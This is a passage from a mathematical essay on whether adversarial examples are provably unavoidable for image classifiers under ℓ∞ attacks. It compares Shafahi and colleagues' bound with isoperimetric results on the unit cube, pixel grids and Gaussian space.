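On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the formula from the previous section gives 86% for V_c = 1 and 72% for V_c = 2 at the same ε, and the guarantee improves as the dimension grows. The cube's ℓ∞ formula does not contain the dimension n, so going from a CIFAR-10 image to a 224×224 photograph can change the guarantee only through the density factor, which may be much larger for the photographs. Shafahi and colleagues must have this in mind when they call the bound "vacuous for large n".

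### Where the attacker's freedom drops out

The guarantee on the cube becomes weak because the proof converts between norms using only the fact that the ℓ∞ distance is at most the ℓ2 distance. The proof for the sphere does the same.

The guarantee becomes weak because its proof uses only the points within an ℓ2 distance ε of a picture. These points form a ball, while the points within an ℓ∞ distance ε form a small cube of side 2ε. The ball fits inside the small cube and touches each face only at its centre. In 3,072 dimensions, the corners of the small cube are about 55 times as far from the picture as the surface of the ball is. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 moves the picture by an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, but the proof allows for a distance of only 8/255, or about 0.031. With 1.74 in the ℓ2 formula, the uncovered share would be about 7 in a million instead of 47%.

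That substitution isn't valid for every classifier, because the theorem must also cover those that use a single coordinate, like the x₁ classifier on the sphere. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extends the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to every ℓp norm with p ≥ 2, including ℓ∞. For independent standard normal coordinates, the bound is still Φ(a + ε), and a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to a coordinate axis attains it. The best bound that holds for all sets in Gaussian space is therefore the same under ℓ∞ as under ℓ2. Changing every coordinate helps an attacker a great deal against some sets, but not against this half-space, which expands the least.

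The guarantee on the cube is weak under ℓ∞ attacks for two reasons. The cube's ℓ2 guarantee needs an ε of order 1, and the proof uses the same ε for the ℓ∞ norm, in which 1 is the whole width of the cube. Keeping ε the same weakens the guarantee less on the sphere, because the ℓ2 guarantee there already reaches 99% at an ε of 0.052 in 3,072 dimensions, compared with 0.93 for the cube.

### A weaker question: is any point attackable?

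Theorem 2 bounds the share of a class that is mislabelled or attackable. Shafahi and colleagues also ask when a class must have at least one image with an adversarial example, a much weaker demand. Their Theorem 4 gives a condition on the support of the class, the region where its density is above zero. For a class with f_c < 1/2 and any p ≥ 2, some image in the class has an adversarial example within ε if the support has a volume of at least

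½ × exp(−πε²).

The proof expands the support instead of the region with other labels. If the expanded support fills more than half of the cube, it can't fit inside the region labelled c, which fills less than half, so some point with another label must lie within ε of the support. By the Gaussian bound, the expanded support fills more than half of the cube when α + √(2π)·ε is above 0. For negative α, Φ(α) is at most ½ × exp(−α²/2), and solving for the volume gives the condition on the support's size.

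This condition has no density factor, so it can hold despite a sharp peak in the density if the support is large enough. Under ℓ2, the required volume can be tiny. For one attack that Shafahi and colleagues illustrate, with an ℓ2 size of 10, the condition requires a volume of only about 2 × 10^−137. But in many dimensions, a region with a tiny volume can still be wide. In the CIFAR-10 cube, a smaller cube with sides of 0.90 has this volume. Shafahi and colleagues caution that the condition can hold even when its ε is not small.

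Under ℓ∞, the required volume is at least ½ × exp(−π) ≈ 0.022 for every ε up to 1. At ε = 8/255 it is 0.498, so the support has to fill almost half of the cube. If ten classes have supports that don't overlap, at least one support fills no more than a tenth of the cube, and the condition for that class requires an ε of at least 0.72. The half-brightness class fills 2^−3072 of the cube, so the condition fails for it at every ε up to 1.

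### The authors' verdict

Shafahi and colleagues call the weakness odd and conclude that proving that adversarial examples exist in the cube seems inherently harder under ℓ∞. They call the simplified bound "actually quite tight" because some sets in the cube have ℓ∞ expansions that "nearly match" it.

They don't print any of these sets or calculate how closely one matches the bound. The claim also can't hold for the simplified bound at every ε. When ε is below 0.149, that bound gives a negative share of the cube, but a set that starts with half of the cube always covers at least half after expansion. At the attack sizes used in practice, the claim can therefore only apply to the full bound, which is 53.1% of the cube at ε = 8/255.

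## Can any proof do better on the cube when a class fills half of it?

A guarantee has to hold for every classifier, so a single very robust classifier limits what any proof can show. Such a classifier is easy to describe on the cube, although Shafahi and colleagues leave it out.

### A classifier that uses one coordinate

A classifier could assign label c when the first coordinate, x₁, is below 1/2 and another label otherwise. Its label for a CIFAR-10 image would depend on one colour value of one pixel and not on the other 3,071 values. The region labelled c is a coordinate half-space, the set of points whose value in one coordinate is below a threshold.

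An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change every coordinate at once by up to ε, but only the change to x₁ affects the label. The region with the other label, x₁ ≥ 1/2, therefore expands to x₁ ≥ 1/2 − ε, which has volume exactly 1/2 + ε. This is the interval example with unused coordinates added, so the volume is the same in 3,072 dimensions as in one.

The table compares this volume with the full form of the Gaussian bound, Φ(√(2π)·ε), which no set of volume 1/2 can fall below.

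| ε | Volume of the expanded half-space | Full Gaussian bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.53137 | 0.53134 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.6000 | 0.5990 | 0.0010 |
| 0.25 | 0.7500 | 0.7346 | 0.0154 |

For small ε the difference is about (π/3)·ε³. It is this small because the proof loses no precision at the start of the expansion. The cut at x₁ = 1/2 corresponds to a half-space in Gaussian space, and it lies in the middle of the cube, where the map from Gaussian space shrinks distances least. The proof loses precision only as the cut moves away from the middle.

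Shafahi and colleagues were therefore right that some sets nearly match their bound, as long as this means the full bound. At ε = 8/255, a better proof could raise the guaranteed volume by at most 0.003 percentage points.

Suppose the data of class c are spread evenly over the half of the cube where x₁ is below 1/2, and the data of a second class over the other half. Both density factors are 2, and the classifier that splits the cube at x₁ = 1/2 makes no ordinary errors. An attack of size 8/255 can flip a point's label only if x₁ is within 8/255 of 1/2. This holds for 2 × 8/255 ≈ 6.3% of each class, so about 94% of each class is safe in any dimension.

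Suppose class c is uniform on x₁ < 0.468 and the second class is uniform on x₁ > 0.532, which leaves a small gap around the cut. An ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 can't move any point of either class across the cut, even though the two classes together cover about 94% of the cube. Each class has a density factor of about 2.14. So at this attack size, no guarantee based only on the class fraction and the density factor can cover classes that fill half of the cube and have a density factor of 2.14 or more.

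### How fast a set grows under ℓ∞

The Gaussian bound and the half-space leave a small gap, in which some other set might grow even less than the half-space. To rule this out, one needs the ℓ∞ boundary of a set A, the rate at which its volume grows at the start of an ℓ∞ expansion:

ℓ∞ boundary of A = limit of [vol A(h) − vol A] / h as h approaches 0.

For a set whose surface is not too rough, Barthe and Huou (2018), in *Perimeters, uniform enlargement and high dimensions*, give this rate as an integral over the surface:

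ℓ∞ boundary of A = ∫ (|n₁| + … + |n_n|) dS,

where (n₁, …, n_n) is the outward normal vector of length 1 at each point of the surface. On the cube, only the part of the surface inside the cube counts.

The term in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of the normal vector. It appears because an attacker can change every coordinate by h, and changing coordinate i can move a point outwards by h × |nᵢ|. These movements add up, so the surface moves outwards by h times the ℓ1 norm.

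In the unit square, the vertical cut x₁ = 1/2 and the diagonal cut x₁ + x₂ = 1 both divide the area in half. The vertical cut has length 1 and normal (1, 0), so its ℓ∞ boundary is 1. The diagonal cut has length √2, and its normal (0.707, 0.707) has ℓ1 norm √2, so its ℓ∞ boundary is √2 · √2 = 2. The region below the diagonal therefore initially grows twice as fast as the region to the left of the vertical cut.

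The ℓ1 norm can also change which of two shapes has the smaller boundary. A quarter-disc of area 0.2 in a corner of the square has an edge of length 0.79, shorter than the 0.89 of a small corner square of the same area. But the quarter-disc's ℓ∞ boundary is 1.01, while the small square's is still 0.89 because its edges are parallel to the axes.

Barthe and Huou point out that the ℓ∞ boundary equals ordinary surface area for any set whose faces are all perpendicular to coordinate axes. Replacing a smooth set's slopes with finer and finer staircases gives sets of this kind, and their surface areas approach the smooth set's ℓ∞ boundary. For example, a staircase along the diagonal of the unit square has a total length of 2 however small its steps are. Finding the set that grows least under ℓ∞ therefore means minimizing ordinary surface area among sets with faces perpendicular to the axes.

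### No set grows more slowly

The ℓ1 norm of a vector of length 1 is never below 1, so the ℓ∞ boundary of a set is at least its ordinary surface area inside the cube. According to Glaudo, Hadwiger proved in 1972 that a set filling half of the cube has a surface area of at least 1. Glaudo also showed that only half-cubes attain the Gaussian bound at this volume, so every other set of volume 1/2 initially grows faster than a half-cube.

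This argument covers only infinitesimally small attacks, because expanding the set pushes its volume above 1/2. Yu's theorem covers volumes within 0.0144 of 1/2, which extends the argument to attacks of up to 0.0144, less than half the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Yu conjectures that the minimum surface area stays at 1 for volumes within 1/2 − 1/π ≈ 0.182 of 1/2, which would be more than enough for that budget.

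Under ℓ∞, an older theorem covers an even wider range of class sizes. In *Edge-isoperimetric inequalities in the grid*, Bollobás and Leader (1991) considered a grid with k points along each of n axes, where an edge joins two points if they are one step apart along a single axis. They proved that a set containing between a quarter and three quarters of the kⁿ points has at least k^(n−1) edges to the points outside it.

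To apply this to the cube, we divide it into kⁿ equal cells, one for each grid point. Each edge between a point in the set and a point outside it corresponds to a face shared by two cells, with area 1/k^(n−1). Since there are at least k^(n−1) such edges, the surface area is at least 1. The faces are all perpendicular to coordinate axes, so the ℓ∞ boundary equals this area. Staircase approximations on ever finer grids extend the result to other sets, so any set with a volume between 1/4 and 3/4 has an ℓ∞ boundary of at least 1.

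The minimum growth at any attack size up to 1/4 follows by adding up these rates.

1. Let R′ be the region with labels other than c, and let V(t) be its volume after an ℓ∞ expansion by t. If f_c ≤ 1/2, then V(0) is at least 1/2.
2. Expanding by t and then by a further h gives the same set as expanding by t + h. The rate at which V grows at t is therefore the ℓ∞ boundary of the set already expanded by t.
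3. By the theorem of Bollobás and Leader, this rate is at least 1 for as long as V(t) is at most 3/4.
4. After an attack of size ε, then, either V has grown by at least ε or it has already passed 3/4. For ε up to 1/4, V(ε) is at least 1/2 + ε in both cases.

The coordinate half-space attains this minimum. For a class that fills half of the cube, the largest possible safe set therefore has a volume of exactly 1/2 − ε whenever ε is at most 1/4, in every dimension. The best possible version of Theorem 2 under ℓ∞ attacks replaces the normal tail with this value:

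1 − U_c × (1/2 − ε).

At ε = 8/255 and U_c = 2, this gives 6.27%, and so does the full Gaussian form.

Adding up the least growth at each stage gives an exact total here, because a coordinate half-space expands into another coordinate half-space, and these have the least ℓ∞ boundary at every volume from 1/2 to 3/4. The warning by Ismailov and colleagues about such sums therefore doesn't apply. The Gaussian bound is slightly too low because the growth rate it guarantees falls as the volume rises, from 1 at volume 1/2 to about 0.80 at volume 3/4.

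### Where the half-space stops being best

The half-space loses its advantage when the attack is very large. A classifier that assigns label c exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both below 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 also gives c half of the cube, but the region is a box in two coordinates, placed in a corner. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε shortens both sides of the box by ε, so the safe set has volume (0.707 − ε)². A box in three coordinates that fills half of the cube has sides of about 0.794.

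The table gives the volume of the safe set for each region, as a share of the cube.

| ε | Half-space | Box in two coordinates | Box in three coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 46.9% | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| 0.25 | 25.0% | 20.9% | 16.1% |
| 0.4 | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.005% | 0.08% |

The boxes lose volume faster than the half-space at first because an attacker can leave them through more than one face, but they are also wider. An attack of size 0.5 can move every point of the half-space across the cut, but it can't move some points near the corner of the two-coordinate box out of the box. The rest of the cube therefore expands to 95.7% of the volume for the two-coordinate box, compared with 100% for the half-space. The full Gaussian bound at ε = 0.5 is 89.5%, so the true minimum lies between 89.5% and 95.7%.

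The two-coordinate box's safe set becomes larger than the half-space's when ε passes √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. Between 0.25 and 0.414, the half-space still has a larger safe set than these boxes, but the argument above no longer shows that no other region has a larger one. Attacks of this size are far beyond normal practice.

A two-coordinate corner box of volume v has a smaller ℓ∞ boundary than a half-space when v is below 1/4. Its sides are √v, so its boundary is 2√v, compared with 1 for the half-space. For volumes above 3/4, the complement of such a box has a smaller boundary than a half-space, because a set and its complement share the same surface.

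The best sets on either side of the limit don't fit inside one another. Among boxes and strips in the unit square, the best shape for an area of 0.24 is a square of side 0.49, and the best for an area of 0.26 is a strip of width 0.26, which is too narrow to contain the square. On the sphere, the best sets are spherical caps, and those around a fixed pole are nested, meaning that each contains all the smaller ones. Each cap also expands into a larger one, so a single inequality covers every attack size there.

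Bollobás and Leader describe their isoperimetric inequality as apparently the first whose best sets are not nested. In *Edge Isoperimetry of Lattices*, Strachan and Swanepoel (2026) attribute this to the best sets on a finite grid changing shape, from cubes when the set is small compared with the grid to half-grids when it is large.

Nesting also matters for proofs. A common method, compression, pushes the points of a set towards one side of the grid, one dimension at a time, without increasing the set's boundary. In *Vertex Isoperimetric Inequalities for a Family of Graphs on Z^k*, Veomett (2012) used compression to find the best sets for a family of infinite grids. Compression relies heavily on the best sets being nested, both in the grid itself and in its lower-dimensional counterparts.

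### Why the uniform distribution is a special case

The cube is a product space whose coordinates are independent and all have the same distribution. For some other distributions, coordinate half-spaces grow least under ℓ∞ expansion at every volume. In *Isoperimetric problem for uniform enlargement* (1997), where "uniform enlargement" means ℓ∞ expansion, Bobkov studied which sets grow least and found sets that are asymptotically optimal for an infinite product of exponential distributions.

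Barthe and Huou state a general criterion that goes back to Bobkov's doctoral thesis. Let f be the density of a single coordinate and F its cumulative distribution function. The half-line to the left of a point x has probability t = F(x), and the rate at which this probability grows when the half-line expands is the density at its end point:

J(t) = f(F⁻¹(t)).

A coordinate half-space of volume t has the same growth rate in every dimension, because the other coordinates don't affect it. Suppose that J is concave and that J(t) = J(1 − t). Coordinate half-spaces then have the least ℓ∞ boundary at every volume and in every dimension if, for all a and b between 0 and 1,

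J(ab) ≤ a·J(b) + b·J(a).

The right-hand side is the growth rate of a box. Take a half-space of volume a in one coordinate and a half-space of volume b in another. The points that lie in both form a box of volume ab. Under ℓ∞ the attacker can change both coordinates by the full amount h at once, so the box expands to a volume of about

(a + h·J(a)) × (b + h·J(b)),

and for small h this grows at the rate a·J(b) + b·J(a). The condition therefore requires that no such box grow more slowly than a half-space of the same volume. It is clearly necessary, since a box that grew more slowly would be a counterexample. It is much less obvious that checking boxes is enough. Barthe and Huou give a longer condition that covers far more shapes, and report that most of Bobkov's proof consists of showing that it reduces to the simple one when J is concave.

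On the cube, each coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 and J(t) = 1 for every t strictly between 0 and 1. The condition becomes

1 ≤ a + b,

which fails for many pairs. With a = b = 0.4, for example, the box has a volume of 0.16 and an ℓ∞ boundary of only 0.8. For a given volume v = ab, the sum a + b is smallest when both are √v, so some box beats the half-space exactly when 2√v is below 1. That is the limit of 1/4 again.

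The logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than the normal, satisfies the condition. Its growth rate is J(t) = t(1 − t), and substituting this reduces the condition to (1 − a)(1 − b) ≥ 0, which always holds.

A logistic density fades to 0 far from the centre, so the boundary of a half-space of small volume lies where there are few points, and the half-space grows slowly. The uniform density is as high next to a face of the cube as it is in the middle, so a thin slab along a face grows at the same rate as half of the cube.

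In high dimensions, boxes in more coordinates have even smaller boundaries at small volumes. A box in r coordinates with volume v has an ℓ∞ boundary of r × v^(1 − 1/r). At v = 0.01, a box in five coordinates has a boundary of about 0.126, an eighth of the half-space's. Barthe and Huou show that, for a broad class of distributions, the least boundary over all dimensions is at most a constant times v × ln(1/v) at small volumes. So half-spaces in the cube are not optimal at small volumes, even up to a constant factor.

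None of this carries over directly to the ℓ2 problem. *Large Deviations Principle for Isoperimetry and Its Equivalence to Nonlinear Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Yu, 2025) stresses how much the two problems differ. For ℓ∞, Bobkov worked out how the least boundary behaves as the dimension grows, but for ℓ2 this is still unknown except in special cases such as Gaussian space.

### The Gaussian counterpart

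The normal distribution also passes the test. Barthe and Huou cite an easier sufficient condition, that −1/J″ is concave, where J″ is the second derivative of J. For the standard normal distribution, −1/J″ is J itself, which is concave. Coordinate half-spaces therefore have the least ℓ∞ boundary at every volume in Gaussian space. Expanding one of these half-spaces gives another, so adding up their growth shows that a set with volume Φ(a) has volume at least Φ(a + ε) after expanding by ε, and that this minimum is exact. Prescott and colleagues proved the same ℓ∞ inequality in a different way.

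Their theorem also covers normal distributions whose coordinates are correlated or have different variances. Let Σ be the covariance matrix. For every p from 2 upwards, including ∞, a set of probability Φ(a) expands under an ℓp attack of size ε to a probability of at least

Φ(a + ε / ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p),

where ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p is the largest factor by which the matrix Σ^(1/2) can stretch the ℓp length of a vector. Under ℓ2 and with unequal variances, a half-space perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance attains the bound. Prescott and colleagues note that for a general p and Σ it is hard to tell whether any set attains it.

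For ℓ∞, the stretch factor is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of Σ^(1/2). Correlation can make it large. If 3,072 coordinates each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 39. The theorem then guarantees only as much growth as an attack 39 times smaller would cause with independent coordinates.

A small change to the argument removes this loss. Write the random point as its mean plus Σ^(1/2)z, where z is a standard normal vector. If z changes by a vector v, each coordinate of the point changes by at most that coordinate's standard deviation times the ℓ2 length of v. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the ℓ2 length of each row of Σ^(1/2) is the standard deviation of the matching coordinate. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality for z then gives

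Φ(a + ε / σ_max),

where σ_max is the largest standard deviation of any single coordinate. A half-space that uses only that coordinate expands to exactly this probability. So under ℓ∞ attacks, a coordinate half-space grows least for every normal distribution, whatever the correlations, and it does so at every volume and every attack size. On the cube, this holds only in the middle range of volumes.

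### Pixels with 256 levels

Each colour value in a digital image has only 256 levels, so the possible images form a finite grid inside the cube. If a classifier assigns label c when the first value is one of the lowest 128 levels, an attack of 8/255, or eight levels, can flip the label of images whose first value is in the top eight of those levels. These make up 8/128 = 6.25% of the images labelled c, close to the 6.27% on the continuous cube.

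In *Discrete Isoperimetric Inequalities on the Strong Products of Paths*, Wang (2025) studied grids where two points are neighbours if they differ by at most one level in every coordinate, so diagonal steps count as single steps. The vertex boundary of a set consists of the points outside it that have a neighbour inside it. An ℓ∞ attack of one level adds exactly these points to the set.

Wang solved the problem for a square grid of m × m points, which would describe images with two values. For a set of k points, the smallest possible vertex boundary is approximately

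- 2√k if k is at most m²/4,
- m if k is between m²/4 and 3m²/4,
- 2√(m² − k) if k is larger.

Dividing these numbers by m gives the ℓ∞ boundaries, in the unit square, of a corner square, a half-space and the complement of a corner square, with the same limits at 1/4 and 3/4. The change of shape appears even in a 4 × 4 grid, where four points in a corner square have five boundary points but four points in a column along one side have only four.

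The proof uses compression. Wang pushes all the points in the set down and then to the left, and shows that neither step increases the total number of points in the set and its boundary. He then compares the possible shapes by whether they reach neither, one or both of the grid's top-left and bottom-right corners.

On a grid that starts at 0 in each coordinate and has no upper limit, a column can never reach a far side. Wang proved that in two dimensions, the sets with the smallest vertex boundary fill a square in the corner, completing one size before starting the next. A set of k points therefore has a vertex boundary of at least 2√k + 1 when k is a perfect square. Wang conjectures that filling cubes in the same way is best in every dimension, and lists both this and the finite grid in higher dimensions as future work.

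Counting edges instead of points changes the answer. On the infinite two-dimensional grid with diagonal steps, the sets with the fewest edges to the outside include certain octagons, according to Strachan and Swanepoel, and the edge problem is still open in three or more dimensions. The number of points matters more for adversarial examples, because one neighbour with another label is enough to make an image attackable.

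The result for the cube also covers a class that fills half of a finite grid, so this case doesn't depend on solving Wang's open problems. If we replace each grid point with a cell of side 1/m, a set of points becomes a union of cells in the unit cube, and adding all the set's neighbours, including diagonal ones, expands that union by 1/m under ℓ∞. In every dimension, a set with at least half of the grid points therefore grows to contain at least a share 1/2 + j/m of them after j such steps, for any j up to m/4.

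With 256 levels and eight steps, that share is 136/256, or 53.125%. A classifier that separates the lowest 128 levels of one colour value from the highest 128 reaches exactly this share, whether the image has two values or 150,528.

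## Which parts of the weakness come from the proof?

A better proof could barely strengthen the guarantee for a class that fills half of the cube. But most datasets have more than two classes, and their images aren't spread evenly over the cube. In both cases, the proof gives a weaker guarantee than necessary.

### Small classes

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so every ImageNet classifier must assign at least one of them no more than a thousandth of the cube. Theorem 2 treats such a class as if it filled half. Shafahi and colleagues therefore add a refined bound that depends on the class fraction f_c. For every p from 2 upwards, it is

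1 − U_c × Φ̂(α + √(2π)·ε),

where Φ̂(x) = 1 − Φ(x) is the upper tail of the normal distribution and α = Φ⁻¹(1 − f_c). At f_c = 1/2, this is the full form of Theorem 2.

Suppose a class is spread evenly over a region that fills a thousandth of the cube, and the classifier labels exactly that region c. Then U_c is 1,000 and α is about 3.09. At ε = 8/255 the tail is 0.000765, so the bound guarantees that 23.5% of the class is attackable. (Shafahi and colleagues write that ε should be roughly f_c or smaller for the bound to be meaningful. That can't be a requirement, since the bound only improves as ε grows.)

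The theorem of Bollobás and Leader shows how much of this class is attackable at the very least. Its general form, as restated by Diskin and Samotij (2024), in *Isoperimetry in Product Graphs*, also covers sets that fill less than a quarter of the grid. Carried over to the cube, it gives every set of volume v ≤ 1/2 an ℓ∞ boundary of at least

the minimum of r × v^(1 − 1/r) over r = 1, 2, …, n.

The expression inside the minimum is the ℓ∞ boundary of a corner box in r coordinates, so one of these boxes has the smallest boundary of any set. Barthe and Huou say that Bollobás and Leader studied ℓ∞ expansion on the continuous cube to solve the grid problem.

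At volume v = 0.001, a box in three coordinates has a boundary of 0.030, and a box in twenty has 0.028. Seven coordinates give the smallest boundary, 0.0188. The Gaussian bound guarantees a boundary of only 0.0084, less than half that of any set of this volume.

The seven-coordinate box contains the images in which seven chosen values are all below 0.373. An attack of size 8/255 can change each value by up to 0.031. This leaves 54% of the box safe, so 46% of the class is attackable.

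Some other region might still do better, because the best shape can change as the safe set shrinks. A simpler inequality from Diskin and Samotij nearly rules this out. It puts the boundary at e·v·ln(1/v) or more, where e ≈ 2.718, and it is never weaker than the Bollobás–Leader bound by more than a factor of 1.214. Let v be the volume of the safe set as the attack grows. Since v falls at a rate of at least e·v·ln(1/v), the quantity ln(1/v) grows at a rate of at least e times itself. After an attack of size ε it has therefore multiplied by at least exp(e·ε), and the safe set has a volume of at most f_c raised to that power. Under ℓ∞, the refined bound can thus become

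1 − U_c × f_c^exp(e·ε)

for every class with f_c ≤ 1/2, in every dimension. For the class that fills a thousandth of the cube, this guarantees 45.9%, and the box attains 46.0%.

The next table repeats the comparison for other class sizes at ε = 8/255. Each class is spread evenly over the region the classifier assigns to it. The Bollobás–Leader bound implies that no region can improve on the box by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

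| Class fraction | Attackable share, refined Gaussian bound | Attackable share, best corner box | Coordinates the box uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 1 |
| 1/10 | 13.1% | 18.9% | 2 |
| 1/100 | 19.1% | 33.7% | 5 |
| 1/1,000 | 23.5% | 46.0% | 7 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 32.4% | 70.8% | 14 |

The gap widens as the class gets smaller because the true boundary is about e·v·ln(1/v), while the Gaussian bound scales only as v·√ln(1/v). The best number of coordinates for the box is close to ln(1/v), which makes each side about 1/e ≈ 0.37 long whatever the volume. A smaller class therefore gets a box with more coordinates, and each extra coordinate gives the attacker another face to cross.

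The loss occurs in the step that maps Gaussian space to the cube. In Gaussian space, the most robust region with a volume of 0.001 is the half-space z₁ > 3.09. The map T turns it into the slab x₁ > 0.999, which is only 0.001 wide. An attack of size 8/255 can move a point about 31 times that far. The proof assumes that T divides distances by only 2.51, as it does in the middle of the cube, but at z₁ = 3.09 T divides them by about 297.

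Every class can have a corner box, so none has to be more fragile than the rest. Cutting each of ten values at 1/2 divides the cube into 1,024 equal boxes, each in a corner of its ten coordinates. If each box is a class, an attack of 8/255 can change the label of 47.7% of every class, which leaves about 52% safe in any dimension. For 1,000 classes, a better proof therefore roughly doubles the guarantee, and no proof can raise it further. A guarantee of 99% at this ε would require about 3 × 10^22 equal classes.

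### Large attacks and the centre of the cube

For very large attacks, an argument that doesn't use isoperimetry gives a stronger result than the theorem. Every point of the cube lies within ℓ∞ distance 1/2 of the centre, the grey image whose values are all 1/2. The classifier must assign this image to some class. At ε = 1/2, an attacker can turn any image into the grey one, so every image from any other class is either already misclassified or can be attacked successfully.

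Theorem 2 doesn't show this, because at ε = 1/2 its full form guarantees only 79% for a class that fills half of the cube with a density factor of 2, and less for denser classes. The argument from the centre gives 100% at any density for every class except the one that contains the centre. That class can keep some safe points, as the corner box in two coordinates did in the previous section. At ε = 1 this exception disappears, because any two points of the cube are within reach of each other, so no class has a safe point if the classifier uses at least two labels.

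The argument also works on smaller cubes. If every class contains only images with pixel values between 0 and 1/2, every image lies within 1/4 of the grey image whose pixels are all 1/4. At ε = 1/4, all classes but one are again completely exposed. This doesn't follow from Theorem 2, because the density factors are at least 2^3072.

Researchers can use the same reasoning to check an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends running every attack once without a limit on its size. If the attack doesn't reach 100% success, it was applied incorrectly. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, no classifier can keep more than 10% accuracy against the best ℓ∞ attack of size 1/2. A higher measured accuracy means the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

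None of this helps at 8/255, because an ℓ∞ attack of that size can move images to a common point only if they all lie within 8/255 of it.

### The density factor

The last step of the proof uses the product U_c × δ, which is exact only if the density is at its peak throughout the safe set. A single small peak elsewhere can therefore make the guarantee vacuous.

Suppose 99% of a class is spread evenly over half of the cube and the remaining 1% sits in a region with a billionth of the volume. The density factor is about 10 million, far too high for Theorem 2. But we can count all of that 1% as safe and bound the rest separately. The rest has a density of 1.98, so at ε = 8/255 the safe share is at most 1.98 × 0.4686 + 0.01 ≈ 93.8%. At least 6.2% of the class is therefore mislabelled or attackable, nearly the same as without the dense region. In general, if the safe set has a volume of at most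 δ, the safe share can't exceed the largest share of the class that fits into a volume of δ. This bound is never worse than U_c × δ, and a dense region that holds little of the class hardly affects it.

Setting aside the densest part of a class doesn't help if the whole class is concentrated, as seems to be true of photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the share of the cube that image classes occupy by fitting a box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. For a set of seed photographs at 32×32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about exp(−0.80 × 3,072). If a class lies inside such a box, its density factor is at least 10^1067. At 96×96 pixels, the exponent per dimension rose from 0.80 to 2.91. Food photographs and AI-generated images gave similar results.

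These figures are rough. A box around fewer images than there are dimensions has no volume, so the researchers had to generate at least 30,000 images per class, mostly by flipping, rotating, cropping or otherwise altering the originals. But the theorem would fail even if the figures were wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude. At ε = 1, the simplified bound guarantees nothing for density factors above about 145. With the exponent printed in the paper, that limit would be about 3,400. For a class fraction of a thousandth, the refined Gaussian bound works for density factors up to 92 million, and the improved bound given above works up to about 10^45.

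Shafahi and colleagues expected the density factor of simple image classes to grow with the dimension. Their summary page suggests that complex classes may have a much lower factor, which could make the guarantee meaningful. For the seed and food photographs, the box estimates are evidence against this.

### When concentration protects a class

A large density factor doesn't always make attacks much harder. Suppose classes use the full range of pixel values, and we remove from each the images in which any value lies within 8/255 of 0 or 1. The remaining images fill a cube with sides of 0.937. In 3,072 dimensions, this multiplies the density factor by about 10^86, but it hardly changes what an attacker can do.

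The enlarged MNIST digits are an even more extreme case. They lie in a subspace with no volume, so their density factor is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing for them. But Shafahi and colleagues' argument about these images also works for ℓ∞, with the same ε for both sizes, because neither copying pixels nor averaging a block increases the largest change to any pixel. The best possible classifier for the enlarged images is therefore exactly as robust as the best one for the originals.

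In other cases, concentration does protect the data. Pal and colleagues describe two classes that each fill a thin slab through the middle of the cube. In one class the first coordinate is always close to its middle value, and in the other the second coordinate is. If the cube has sides of 1 and the slabs have thickness w, both density factors are 1/w. The slabs cross, but a classifier can choose the class whose coordinate is closer to 1/2. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size ε, at most a fraction w + 4ε of each class is then mislabelled or attackable. With very thin slabs and ε = 8/255, about 87% of each class is safe. The density factor can be as large as one likes, and no valid proof could show that more than the remaining 13% is mislabelled or attackable.

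These cases differ in whether the classes share the region where they are concentrated. This is clear when the guarantee is applied to a smaller cube that contains the data. An attack of size ε in a cube with sides of 1/2 is equivalent to one of size 2ε in the unit cube. If two classes each fill half of the smaller cube, their density factor relative to it is only 2, and the exact result for half-cube classes guarantees that at least 12.5% of one of the classes is mislabelled or attackable at 8/255. If the smaller cube contains only one class, the classifier can label all of it c. The class fraction within that cube is then 1, and the guarantee no longer applies.

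Pal and colleagues prove a general version of the positive half. If most of each class lies in its own set, and few images of any class lie within 2ε of another class's set, then a robust classifier exists. It labels the ε-expansion of each set with the corresponding class, leaving out the regions where expansions overlap.

Pal and colleagues also prove the converse result that a robust classifier can exist only if some class has most of its images in an exponentially small volume. Their proof is for ℓ2, and they expect the reasoning to extend to other ℓp norms. The coordinate half-space is robust to ℓ∞ attacks in any dimension, and each of its classes fills half of the cube. It is still consistent with an ℓ∞ version of the converse, because Pal and colleagues assume that the data lie far enough from the edge of the space that no attack can leave it. On the cube, this forces every value to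 stay at least ε away from 0 and 1. For ε = 8/255, this alone reduces the available volume to about 10^−86, so two classes that divide this inner cube between them already count as concentrated under ℓ∞.

One can also measure a set's size by the share of the data it contains instead of by its volume. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) uses samples to estimate how fast sets from a chosen family grow under this measure. Its experiments suggested that concentration of measure was not the only reason the classifiers of the time were vulnerable.

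### Adding noise to thin data

Images may lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the cube, which would make the density factor infinite. Shafahi and colleagues handle this case by adding random noise of up to ε₁ to every pixel. The noisy images fill a positive volume, so the theorem applies to them with an attack of size ε₂. If a noisy image is mislabelled or attackable, the original image is within ε₁ + ε₂ of a point with another label, so the guarantee holds for the original data at this larger attack size. Some attacks already begin with a random step of this kind.

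The argument is valid, but it gives almost no guarantee under ℓ∞. In each direction where the data have no width, the noise gives them a width of 2ε₁, which multiplies the density by 1/(2ε₁). With ε₁ = 4/255, that is a factor of about 32 per missing dimension, while the full form allows a total factor of only 2.13 at ε₂ = 8/255 and 164 at ε₂ = 1 for a half-cube class. One missing dimension therefore makes the guarantee empty at the usual budget of 8/255, and two make it empty at every attack size.

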